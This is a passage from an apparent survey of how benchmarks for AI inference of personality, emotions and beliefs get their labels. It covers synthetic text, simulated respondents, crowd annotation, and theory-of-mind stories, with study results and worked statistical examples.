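The prompt can reverse the effect, however. Yukhymenko and colleagues told their agents to reflect their profiles without stating them outright. The 18 models they tested were about 10% less accurate on the agents' comments than on real Reddit data from an earlier study, though the models ranked in the same order on both. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy mainly to real people sometimes stating their age or where they live. People probably reveal their conscientiousness less directly, so the result may not carry over to personality traits.

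The evidence that models share associations is stronger. Wigler and colleagues tested nine pairings of writer and scorer, most of them from different companies, and the correlations all fell between 0.719 and 0.750. Two of the scorers also had almost identical biases. The researchers take this as a sign that the link between personality and language is a general property of large models. They may be right, but we would expect the same results if all the models had learned the same stereotypes.

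*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recommends using one family of models to write synthetic CVs and another to score them. This guards against a model's preference for its own style. In one of Wigler's checks, for example, models had to match each story to one of five personality descriptions. Gemini, which had edited the descriptions, got 95% right, compared with 79% for two other models. Using different families does not remove associations that all of them have learned.

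In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on Facebook posts with Big Five scores, and it reached 93.8% accuracy on posts it had not seen. When GPT-4o mini wrote posts to express a given trait level, the classifier recovered that level only 59.2% of the time, compared with 80.4% for posts from generators trained on the same Facebook data as the classifier. GPT-4o mini may have expressed the traits weakly, or in ways the classifier had not learned.

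The 93.8% figure may be circular, because the classifier may have learned mostly to reproduce another program's output. *PsyTEx* (Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) criticises labels that come from word-based models and correlate weakly with actual personality scores, and it appears to include the Facebook scores among them.

### Results on human writing

Bhandarkar and colleagues also tested models on the Essays collection, whose labels come from questionnaires that the student writers filled in. Average accuracy ranged from 52% to 57%, compared with about 50% for guessing. They then had each model mark the passages that revealed a trait, removed those passages and repeated the test.

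For openness, GPT-4o correctly identified 89% of the students labelled high and 20% of those labelled low when given the full essays. Without the marked passages, it identified 46% and 75%. The passages strongly influenced its answers, but overall accuracy was slightly higher without them (60% against 55%). GPT-4o associated certain kinds of writing with openness, but these had little to do with which students had scored high. The same associations would probably work very well on text that a similar model wrote to sound open.

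The life-story result of 0.750 also looks high compared with results from human writing. Wigler and colleagues cite four studies with correlations of 0.37 to 0.53, but caution that the figures are not directly comparable. They also describe 0.750 as 85% of a "human ceiling", the correlation of about 0.89 between two sittings of a longer version of the questionnaire. That ceiling doesn't apply here, because the model that wrote the descriptions received all 60 of a person's answers, including any errors caused by misread items or passing moods. A perfect procedure would recover those errors too and reach a correlation of 1. A model that reads a person's own writing doesn't have access to the errors in their questionnaire.

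The same team had recordings of 248 of these people in conversation, where the personality signal was much weaker, with rank correlations between 0.05 and 0.42, but the conversations were short exchanges in a cooperative task. The team also compared ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability, between each person's story and conversations, and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.27. The researchers count nine of these as significant, but only five meet their corrected threshold of 0.005. Some of the resemblance could also come from the prompts, which included biographical facts from those conversations.

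Outside personality, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had models write new versions of two reading-comprehension benchmarks. The new items were often valid and much cheaper, but they were easier for language models than the human-written originals. Scores on synthetic text probably also overstate how well models infer traits from human writing. The size of the overstatement is unknown because none of these experiments tests the same models on personality in human and synthetic texts of the same length and kind.

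### Simulated respondents

Researchers also use models in place of people in surveys. They describe a person in the prompt, and the model answers the questions as that person. Because real people have answered the same questions, researchers can see what variation is missing from the models' answers.

de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024), in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, had GPT-4 invent 2,000 personas, each with an age, a gender, an occupation and three short phrases. GPT-4 Turbo then completed the BFI-10 ten times for each persona, and the researchers averaged the runs. The mean answers to the ten items correlated at 0.93 with those in a human study. But hardly anyone in this population was careless. The item "does a thorough job" averaged 4.89 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The standard deviations of the other items ranged from 0.24 to 0.78. Averaging ten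 runs removes some variation, so part of this narrowness comes from the method.

The items also grouped neatly by trait. A component analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, put each trait's two items on their own component, with absolute loadings of at least 0.84. But among the people Zhu and colleagues interviewed, the two items for one trait correlated at only about 0.27. Some correlations between traits were also wrong. Extraversion correlated at −0.26 with conscientiousness, compared with 0.21 in published human data, and at 0.50 with psychopathy, compared with 0.01.

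*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares nine newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with data from twenty human sources. Its eleven tests examine how answers change when researchers repeat or reword a question, whether questionnaire items and traits relate to one another as they do in people, and whether the answers match those of real populations, groups, individuals and experiments. The target is always the human result, so a model can fail by answering more consistently than people do.

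People gave the same answer to a repeated personality item about 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models did so more often, with Gemma 4 reaching 99%. When the researchers reworded questions about values, people's answers agreed 85% of the time, and those of eight models agreed every time. Consistent answers could still be incoherent. Llama 4 Scout repeated its answers 93% of the time, but it agreed or disagreed with both of two opposite statements in 21% of cases, compared with 8% for people. Models also left parts of the scale unused. On an eleven-point question about immigration, people chose every option, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only 6 to 10.

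If a trait benchmark used simulated respondents' answers as its criterion, measurement error would mostly stop limiting models' scores, and the models would look better for that reason alone.

### Matching correlations without matching people

Liu et al. (2026), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had them answer nine other psychological scales as each person would. The correlations between scales in the models' answers closely followed those in the human data (R² > 0.88).

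This result describes the population but is little evidence about individuals. If each of the 816 people were randomly given someone else's full set of nine completed scales, the correlations between the scales would stay exactly the same, because each set would still be intact. But the answers would be useless as predictions about the people who now had them.

The models in this study had each person's Big Five answers, but simulated scores can preserve the correlation with those answers and still match people's actual scores poorly. Suppose extraversion correlates at 0.40 with sensation seeking, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A program could multiply each person's extraversion by 0.40 and add enough random noise to give the simulated scores a standard deviation of 1 too. Simulated sensation seeking would then correlate with extraversion at 0.40, as it does in people, but with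 the same people's actual sensation seeking at only 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16.

Without the noise, the predictions would improve to 0.40, but simulated sensation seeking would correlate perfectly with extraversion. The program can't both reproduce the population's correlations and make the best possible guess about each person. Liu et al. also conclude that models can precisely predict individuals' traits. Testing that claim requires a different statistic, the correlation across people between predicted and actual scores on each scale.

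Matching how often people choose each answer shows little about whether simulated answers reproduce the correlations between traits. As a control, Chidichimo and colleagues drew each simulated answer separately from the human distribution for that item. The frequencies were close to the human ones, but the correlations between traits were off by 0.17 on average. In another control, which also approximated the relations between items, they were off by only 0.04.

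### What synthetic text is good for

A researcher who sets the label knows what information went into the text and can find out where it was lost. When Sonnet scored the 1,000-word personality descriptions directly, its scores correlated with the people's own scores at 0.882. After GPT-4.1 turned the descriptions into life stories, the correlation was 0.750, so most of the loss occurred between the description and the scoring of the story.

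Synthetic text also allows controlled contrasts that people can't easily provide. For BIG5-CHAT, Li and colleagues generated replies to the same message that expressed high and low levels of each trait. If a model's extraversion rating changes between two replies meant to differ only in agreeableness, the model may be confusing the two traits. Someone first has to check that the replies differ only in agreeableness.

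Privacy is a strong reason to use invented people. Yukhymenko and colleagues repeated a Reddit study whose original team had kept its real data private for ethical and legal reasons. Having a model rewrite real texts is not a safe alternative for personality research. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), model-generated text suggested people about half a standard deviation less extraverted than the actual authors.

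Another advantage of new items is that a model can't have memorised them. The human data in the Artificial Societies Benchmark, by contrast, are public, so some models may have been trained on them.

A synthetic test can also serve as a minimum requirement. A model that can't recognise extraversion in a text full of obvious signs is unlikely to recognise it in the party message. The test can be easy for this purpose, as long as human readers who don't know the label can see the trait in the text.

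Any further claim needs evidence from people, and the kind of evidence depends on the claim. Chidichimo and colleagues therefore set no general pass mark and ask researchers to choose tests that match their intended use. The last three rows of the table follow their framework, and the other rows apply the same principle to tests of trait inference.

| Intended claim | Evidence still needed from people |
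|---|---|
| A model can recognise an obvious trait | Readers who don't know the label agree that the text shows the trait |
| One model judges personality better than another | The models keep the same order on texts by people with questionnaire scores |
| A model's estimates are accurate for individuals | Estimates match the writers' own scores, person by person, on the kind of text the model will be used for |
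| Simulated answers represent a population | The frequency of every answer, including extreme ones, matches in each relevant group |
| Simulated answers show how traits are related | Correlations between items, between traits and with an outside measure match the human ones |
| Simulated people show how the public would react to a change | The size of the effect matches an experiment with people, and a claim about behaviour is checked against behaviour |

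The last row is hard even for recent models. In one experiment, Chidichimo and colleagues compared how people's and models' ratings of a policy argument changed depending on who was said to be making it. People's ratings changed by an average of 0.52 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' average error in predicting this change ranged from 0.23 points for Grok 4.3 to 1.10 for Claude Opus 5, about twice the size of the change.

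## Labels supplied by crowd workers

Crowd-labelled benchmarks use text written by real people, whose feelings or traits a label could describe. The label usually comes from a stranger paid through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific to read the text. Whether the label is good depends on what it is meant to describe.

### What authors feel, mean and get across

Take another invented post:

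> Last day at the bakery after eleven years. They got me a cake. From another bakery.

Suppose the author is grieving for the job but writes the post as a joke to make friends laugh. Four of the five strangers who read it mark "annoyance", because a cake from a competitor looks like a slight. Their reading is sensible, since they don't know how the staff get on, and the author is free to keep the grief private. A model that answers "annoyance" would match a GoEmotions-style label but be wrong about both the grief the author feels and the amusement the author means to express.

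For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked 1,101 people for 7,200 posts, each about an event that had triggered a particular emotion, such as anger or joy. The writers labelled what they had felt during the event and what they had expressed in the post. Three strangers then read each of 1,440 of these posts and tried to infer the writer's labels. The main emotion felt and the main emotion expressed differed in about 10% of posts, ranging from 2% for joy to 15% for disgust. The rate on social media may be higher, because the researchers asked for posts about emotional events and the writers gave both labels from memory in one sitting. Where the two emotions differed, readers' F1 score for identifying the expressed emotion was 0.25 lower than usual.

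What people report feeling may also depend on when they report it. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) measured how well speakers' ratings of their own emotions agreed with observers' ratings in two sets of recordings. They used concordance correlation, which resembles Pearson correlation but also falls when two sets of ratings differ in mean or spread. In one set, speakers rated themselves immediately after a monologue, and agreement was moderate for how positive they felt (0.30) but absent for how excited they felt (−0.04). In the other set, people acted out conversations and rated themselves after watching the recordings, and agreement was higher, at 0.78 for positivity and 0.56 for excitement. The researchers think the delay is the likely reason. People who watch themselves on video are partly in an observer's position, but actors also try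 to make emotions visible, so the delay may not explain all of the difference.

The same team trained models on observers' ratings of podcasts and tested them on the monologues. The best model for excitement reached 0.48 against observers' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. Predictions of how positive speakers felt were better, at around 0.3 for most models, and reached 0.8 on the monologues that a language model had rated most personally significant to the speaker. The last result suggests strangers' labels may be adequate for some material, but the test needs repeating with people judging the significance.

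### How well readers recover the author's answer

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the GoEmotions approach directly in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* They recruited 123 American social media users, who supplied screenshots of 729 of their own posts and marked every emotion expressed in each one, using the 27 GoEmotions categories and "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared its author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) received the same screenshots and nearly the same instructions.

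The researchers took a majority vote within each group and scored it against the author's labels using macro F1. This is the average of the F1 scores for each emotion, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

| Labels from | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographically similar readers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Demographically dissimilar readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
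| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models' lead came from higher recall. They marked more emotions and so found more of the author's, but their labels were no more precise than those of readers similar to the author. Similar readers did slightly better than dissimilar ones, and the difference was statistically significant. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made very little practical difference.

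Many of the 28 categories are similar, such as joy and excitement, so some of the errors are small. When Li and colleagues merged the categories into seven, the scores rose to 0.47, 0.45 and 0.54. Readers still often chose a different kind of emotion from the one the post's author chose. They did best when the post named the feeling or contained a phrase like "thank you". They did badly on posts such as one introducing a pet dove. The owner had labelled that post with love, excitement and optimism.

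The researchers describe their results as evidence about authors' "private states", but authors marked the emotions they believed their posts expressed. Readers might do even worse at recovering what authors felt. Two of the researchers also checked the authors' labels and judged that the post could not reasonably justify 9.2% of them. They kept these labels because an author may have had reasons that a reader can't see. Only 44% of the posts were text alone. The others included images, so the scores don't show how well people or models read emotions from words.

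In *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), newer models identified negative emotions better than human readers did, but still did worse on positive ones. The benchmark contains 1,000 accounts of emotional events, collected from the people who had lived through them. Five readers labelled each of 500 accounts, and readers and models were both scored against what the person had felt. For negative emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had average F1 scores per account of 0.64 and 0.63, compared with 0.56 for individual readers. For positive emotions, the models scored 0.49 and 0.56 and the readers 0.62, although the difference nearly disappears if all the labels are pooled before scoring. GPT-4o had assembled the accounts from the participants' answers to its questions, which may have made them easier for models to follow.

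Agreement is also weak in customer service, a likely use for such models. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants reported their own emotions during conversations, and outside readers labelled them too. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.21 between the two.

### Why agreement and voting are not enough

Benchmark makers usually check crowd labels by measuring how often labellers agree, then keep the majority answer. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They argue that agreement can indicate reliability but is not evidence of validity, because labellers may all misunderstand a concept or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

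Suppose readers judge whether an author meant to express amusement or annoyance, and each reader is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three readers is right 78% of the time, and that of a large enough crowd is almost always right.

Suppose a quarter of the posts are like the bakery joke. Readers pick the author's answer 10% of the time on those posts and 90% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%. The majority answer of three readers is right about 74% of the time, and a larger crowd can't do better than 75%. Adding readers cancels out individual mistakes, but on the misleading posts it makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Agreement rates can't identify those posts, because two readers choose the same answer 82% of the time on both kinds.

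Real readers seem to share some of their errors. In the study by Bagdon and colleagues, the F1 score was 0.57 between pairs of readers and 0.47 between a reader and the post's author. Taking a majority vote of three readers raised the score against the author only to 0.48. Readers also described the event they thought lay behind each post, and their descriptions resembled one another more than they resembled the author's. Readers of the bakery post might similarly all imagine the same thoughtless colleagues. F1 was 0.61 in the quarter of cases where the reader's description was closest to the author's, and 0.34 in the quarter where it was furthest away. But a vote among three readers can't remove much of their individual error, so the small gain from voting doesn't show how much of the error was shared.

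Voting can also damage labels when readers may choose several emotions for a post. If three readers of a happy post mark "joy", "excitement" and "love", no emotion gets two votes and the post gets no label. This probably contributed to a result in the 2025 study, where the majority vote of dissimilar readers shared no emotion with the author's labels for at least half of the posts. A vote can also produce a combination nobody chose. If one reader marks joy and pride, another pride and fear, and a third joy and fear, each emotion gets two votes and the post is labelled with all three.

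In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models a text with its label already in the prompt and asked them to label the text again. The models rejected combined labels more often than individual readers' labels. This suggests that combining labels can make them less plausible, at least to a model, but doesn't show which labels the texts' writers would have accepted.

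### Which traits other people judge well

Other people can know some things about a person better than that person does. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model to explain which traits each judges better. People should judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety. Others should be better judges of highly evaluative traits, which people badly want to be seen as having or not having, because self-judgements of these are more likely to be distorted. To test the model, Vazire compared 165 people's ratings of themselves, and ratings of them by friends and strangers, with behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own neuroticism-related traits, and friends were the best judges of intellect-related traits. All three groups judged extraversion-related traits about equally well.

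Under David Funder's realistic accuracy model, published in 1995, an accurate judgement of personality requires four steps. The person must do something relevant to the trait, the behaviour must be available to the judge, and the judge must notice it and interpret it correctly. In a text benchmark, the choice of text largely settles the first two steps. A more skilful reader or a better model can improve only the last two, so neither can find extraversion in a collection of recipes that contains no sign of it.

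*Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2024), an early study of ChatGPT, illustrates the difference between knowing someone and reading a little of their writing. It used data from 155 Czech people over 15 who had completed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire about themselves. Someone close to each participant, whom the researchers call the partner, had also completed it about them. Each participant wrote four letters of about 200 words: a job application, a holiday letter, a complaint and an apology. Two trained raters, who were not crowd workers, judged the writer's personality from each letter. GPT-3.5 did the same with four versions of the prompt.

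The table gives rank correlations with the writers' own questionnaire scores across all 620 letters.

| Trait | Partner | Two raters | GPT-3.5, four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.70 | 0.09, 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Agreeableness | 0.20 | 0.10, 0.02 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.13, 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Neuroticism | 0.42 | 0.00, 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| Openness | 0.42 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.06 to 0.09 |

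The partners agreed with the writers most about extraversion, which is easy to observe, and least about agreeableness, which is highly evaluative. This partly fits Vazire's model. But a low correlation doesn't show whether the writer or the partner was wrong. Few writers described themselves as disagreeable, which also limits the correlation for agreeableness.

Derner and colleagues report that ChatGPT did better than the human raters on most measures, including average error. That comparison makes ChatGPT look better than it was, because it gave most people similar, socially desirable scores. On a scale from 0 to 4, its extraversion scores had standard deviations of 0.44 to 0.70, compared with 1.03 for the self-reports. Its lowest root mean square error for extraversion was 1.26. Guessing the average self-reported score for every writer would have given an error of 1.03, and the same method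 would have had a lower error than ChatGPT and both raters on all five traits. The model is long outdated, but the raters' near-zero correlations give reason to doubt that a stranger's reading of a short letter can replace a questionnaire.

### When readers' impressions are the right criterion

Some datasets openly measure impressions. ChaLearn First Impressions, released in 2016, contains 10,000 clips of about 15 seconds from YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. Mechanical Turk workers compared pairs of clips and chose, for example, which person seemed friendlier or more organised. The organisers converted these choices into Big Five scores between 0 and 1, which they call "apparent personality". A model that predicts the scores well has learned how strangers judge someone at first sight, including any prejudice about looks, accent or gender. Its predictions have not been compared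 with any measurement of the speaker's own personality.

The organisers measured accuracy as 1 minus the mean absolute error, and the winning team in 2016 scored about 0.91. If the personality scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.15, predicting the average for everyone would score 0.88, only about 0.03 lower.

Apparent personality is the right criterion for a researcher who studies how first impressions affect hiring. Readers' judgements are also the right criterion for a tool that warns people when an email sounds rude. If most recipients find a message rude, the sender's good intentions don't make the warning wrong. Li and colleagues likewise accept outside readers' labels for detecting toxic language and hate speech.

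Crowd workers also need to be suitable readers for the messages they label. Strangers on Prolific may not know that a blunt reply is normal in a particular office. If three colleagues in ten were offended by a message, a majority vote would hide this, so the share of readers who find a message rude is often a more useful label than the majority answer. Readers' judgements can also depend on who they think is speaking. QueerReclaimLex, one of the datasets Chochlakis and colleagues used, contains slurs that LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed, and it has separate harm labels for authors who belong to the group and authors who do not.

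### Crowd workers who use language models

If a crowd worker asks a chatbot for the answer, the researcher unknowingly records a model's label as a human reader's. If the worker was supposed to write about their own life and used a chatbot for that, the text is partly synthetic too.

The best recent evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time. About 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

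The 1% could be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since the study covered only regular ChatGPT users. In a separate survey of 2,500 workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI for a study.

Crowd workers' use of AI seems to vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about privacy with 250 people in July and August 2025. They suspected that under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk had AI help with at least one written answer. They inferred this from signs such as pasted text and could not confirm it, and each version of the survey had only about 50 participants. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little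 sign of fully automated participants on most platforms, but estimated that chatbots had completed 16% of the responses from Mechanical Turk.

Suppose a model agrees with 60% of genuine crowd labels and with every label that workers copied from a chatbot. Its measured agreement is 60.4% if 1% of the labels are copied, and 92% if 80% are copied. Even if copying is rare across a platform, a few workers who rely heavily on chatbots could label a large part of one benchmark. GoEmotions and Social IQa predate ChatGPT, so this problem doesn't affect their original labels.

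Crowd workers can use AI to choose multiple-choice labels as well as to write answers, where researchers often look for it. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's detector does not check. Workers were paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

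*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed answers they believed a model had written. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, neither of which proves that a model wrote the answer. Most of the 44 excluded at least some suspect answers, but six said they had kept some without marking them.

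Replacing the workers with a model would remove the uncertainty about who supplied the labels, and some evidence suggests it would also make the labels more consistent with careful human work. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers labelled texts from published studies and agreed with human coders less than language models did, on both easy and difficult texts. But the coders were also only readers of the texts, so in a benchmark of what writers feel or mean, their labels would also need to be checked against the writers' own answers.

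## Written stories that test the inference of beliefs and intentions

Stories are a convenient way to test theory of mind because an invented character has no thoughts beyond those the story implies, so researchers can check a label against the story alone. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that story-based tests remain common, even though some researchers want models tested in live situations.

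### Working out a false belief

In the classic Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket has separated what Sally believes from what is true. Such abilities appear at around age three or four, according to *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026).

*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example. Leo tells his mother that he wants a red race car. While she queues to pay, he changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot, but the shop is noisy and she doesn't hear. The cars have sold out, so she buys a robot and tells Leo that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo opens the bag and is surprised to find the robot, and it takes several steps to work out why.

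1. Leo's mother didn't hear him change his mind, so she believes he wants the car.
2. Leo doesn't know this, so he believes that she believes he wants the robot.
3. When she says his toy has sold out, she means the car, but he thinks she means the robot.
4. He therefore doesn't expect a robot in the bag.

The second step is a second-order belief, a belief about someone else's belief. Every step uses the rule that characters keep believing what they last saw or heard until they learn otherwise. Computer programs such as ExploreToM can apply this rule. ExploreToM generates random events, such as Beth salting an apple while Anne is in the kitchen, and records which characters know about each one.

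This gives researchers an answer key without the measurement error of a questionnaire. They can also change one event, for example by letting Leo's mother hear him, and see whether a model changes its answer.

The rule works less well for real people, who forget, guess and half-hear things. A real mother might have noticed Leo staring at the robots. The writer of the party message says that Marta thinks they are at home asleep, but could be wrong. Stories also state the crucial fact ("Mom did not hear"), whereas in real life people often have to work out what someone else has missed. A high score therefore shows that a model can apply the rule to facts someone has selected for it, but not that it can find those facts or notice when the rule fails.

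### When readers disagree with the answer key

Ying and colleagues drew 30 items at random from each of the nine benchmark tasks and collected 2,685 responses from 117 participants. Participants agreed with the published answers 69.7% of the time on average, but agreement varied widely from task to task.

| Task | Agreement with the key | Expected from guessing | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% | 33–50% | 300 |
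| BigToM (beliefs and actions) | 82% | 50% | 285 |
| Irony | 73% | 50% | 270 |
| Dark humour | 73% | 50% | 660 |
| Reasoning about fantasy worlds | 73% | 50% | 210 |
| Moral permissibility | 72% | 50% | 330 |
| Social IQa | 68% | 33% | 180 |
| ToMBench, ambiguous stories | 53% | 25% | 120 |
| Social support | 45% | 33% | 330 |

People scored somewhat above chance on the social-support task, which has three possible answers (supportive, neutral and unsupportive), so guessing would give about 33%. Ying and colleagues describe the result as below chance, but they put chance at 50%. The figure for ambiguous stories is rough because it comes from only about four responses per story.

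When readers disagree with the key, which to trust depends on the item. In BigToM the answer follows from the plot, so a vote can't change it, but disagreement is a reason to reread the item. If a few readers say that Noor knows about a swap she didn't see, they have probably misread the story or misused the slider, and the key should stand. But if most readers reject the key for one particular story, the story is probably faulty. Some faulty stories are likely, since not every BigToM template followed its assigned structure.

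Judgement items have no plot that settles the answer. The social-support task includes the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", which the answer key labels unsupportive. Participants rated it 69.4 on average, on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive. In a Social IQa item, Jan searches a house because she is scared that a robber might be there, and the question is why. The key accepts "was afraid of criminals" but not "be safe", though most participants found all the options highly likely. In such items the key records one of several reasonable opinions, so the participants' ratings should take precedence over it.

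A majority answer isn't always a good replacement. For some of the irony items, participants split between the two ends of the scale, and many were confident in their answers. Suppose 60 of 100 readers find a remark ironic and the key says "ironic". A model that always gives that answer scores 100%, while one that reproduces the 60–40 split scores 60%, even though it matches people's answers better. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend that tests of whether a model is human-like compare its distribution of answers with people's. They acknowledge that copying people's errors may be counterproductive where a task has an objectively correct answer.

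### Familiar stories and shortcuts

A model can also answer a false-belief question correctly by recognising the story. The Sally-Anne story appears in many books and web pages, and a model may have learned that the answer is usually the place where the object was first put. Learning a pattern that works on the test, instead of the ability the test is meant to measure, is called shortcut learning.

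In 2023 two research teams reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on false-belief tasks, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without anyone designing it. The psychologist Tomer Ullman soon found that trivial alterations to such stories made models fail. An alteration can expose a model's use of a shortcut. If Anne's box were made of glass and stood in plain view, Sally could see the marble when she came back, but a model that relied on the familiar pattern would still answer "the basket".

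*Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, 2026) cites Ullman and a study by Shapira and colleagues among the evidence that strong scores may depend on shortcuts. Chen and colleagues, who made ToMBench, compare models that rely on shortcuts to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unintended cues. *FANToM* (2023) already cited studies in which models did better when prompted with worked examples or told to reason step by step.

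These failures came from models that are now obsolete, and the CoMMET results show how much newer models have improved on unfamiliar stories. Its text-only test has 399 stories, and a model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question about it correctly, in its own words. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 93% of the stories and GPT-5.4 on 87%, compared with 76% for people. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, reached 79%.

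But CoMMET can't rule out shortcuts. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote each story by imitating an example from an established psychological test, so the plots are familiar even though the wording is new. Models also received feedback after each answer, including a hint if they were wrong. The category that combines beliefs and desires, as in Leo's story, was much harder. Opus 4.7 succeeded on 57% of these stories, while people succeeded on 25%. When Chen and colleagues added pictures that the stories didn't need, Opus 4.7's score fell to 29%, while GPT-5.4's rose from 48% to 57%. The percentages imply only 21 stories, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

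Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, provide more direct evidence that surface details can still matter. They placed the same 120 problems in five settings, including a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception. The setting affected every model's results more than people's. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are about a year older than current models. To find out whether the newest models still depend on familiar plots, researchers would need to give them and people the same pairs of stories, with one story in each pair familiar and the other altered so that the usual answer is wrong.

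### Predicting someone and responding to them

Even a model that isn't using a shortcut may fail to act on what it has worked out. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" for this reason. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. Psychologists can usually test people on prediction alone, because someone who expects an opponent to play rock will play paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume a language model will be this consistent.

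They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a player misses by not making the best response:

regret = Σ(r* − r)

Here r* is the reward for the best response in each round and r is the reward the player gets. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent always plays rock. The best response is paper, which earns 1 every round. A player who chooses all three moves equally often earns 0 on average, so the regret is 1 per round.

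Llama 2 70B came close to that figure over 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move. It predicted the opponent's move correctly 97% of the time, but its regret was 0.97 per round. If it had played the best response to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. A simple learning program had a regret of 0.08.

Game theorists could defend the model, because mixing the three moves equally is the safest strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern. Riemer and colleagues reply that assistants mostly work with ordinary people, who don't play perfectly, and that a good partner adapts to the person it is dealing with. They partly accept another objection, that literal theory of mind may be enough if people want only a prediction and will make the decision themselves.

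Their own results also weaken the argument. They told Llama 3 70B what the opponent was about to play, so it had nothing left to infer. The model still had a regret of 0.24 per round, three times that of the learning program. At least part of its difficulty was therefore in choosing a move, and the researchers suspect that it struggled to reason over a long record of past rounds. So a poor functional score doesn't show that a model misunderstands other people.

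A good functional score doesn't show that a model can predict its opponent's moves, either. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07 against the fixed opponent, although it predicted 64% of the moves. It did badly in the same game against an opponent whose moves depended on earlier rounds, with a regret of 0.91.

Slater and colleagues found that the gap between answering and acting had narrowed in at least one later model. They had models move objects and send characters in and out of rooms to achieve goals such as making one character wrongly believe that an object was in a certain room. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform people. On false-belief goals, it did about as well when acting as when answering questions about matching stories. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on these goals were about an eighth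 as high when acting as when answering questions. The comparison between models and people is not exact, because the human participants used a click-and-drag display.

Liang and Nakamura tried to test social influence in conversation, using scenes in which one of four characters tries to change another's state of mind. Five graduate students averaged 77% and GPT-4o 49%, but the answer key limits what this gap can show. A language model generated a plan for how each character's beliefs and feelings would change, and the dialogue and correct answers followed that plan. Whether encouragement would make a nervous colleague hopeful is a matter of judgement, so an answer marked wrong may only reflect a different judgement. The questions were also multiple-choice, so the models never had to persuade anyone.

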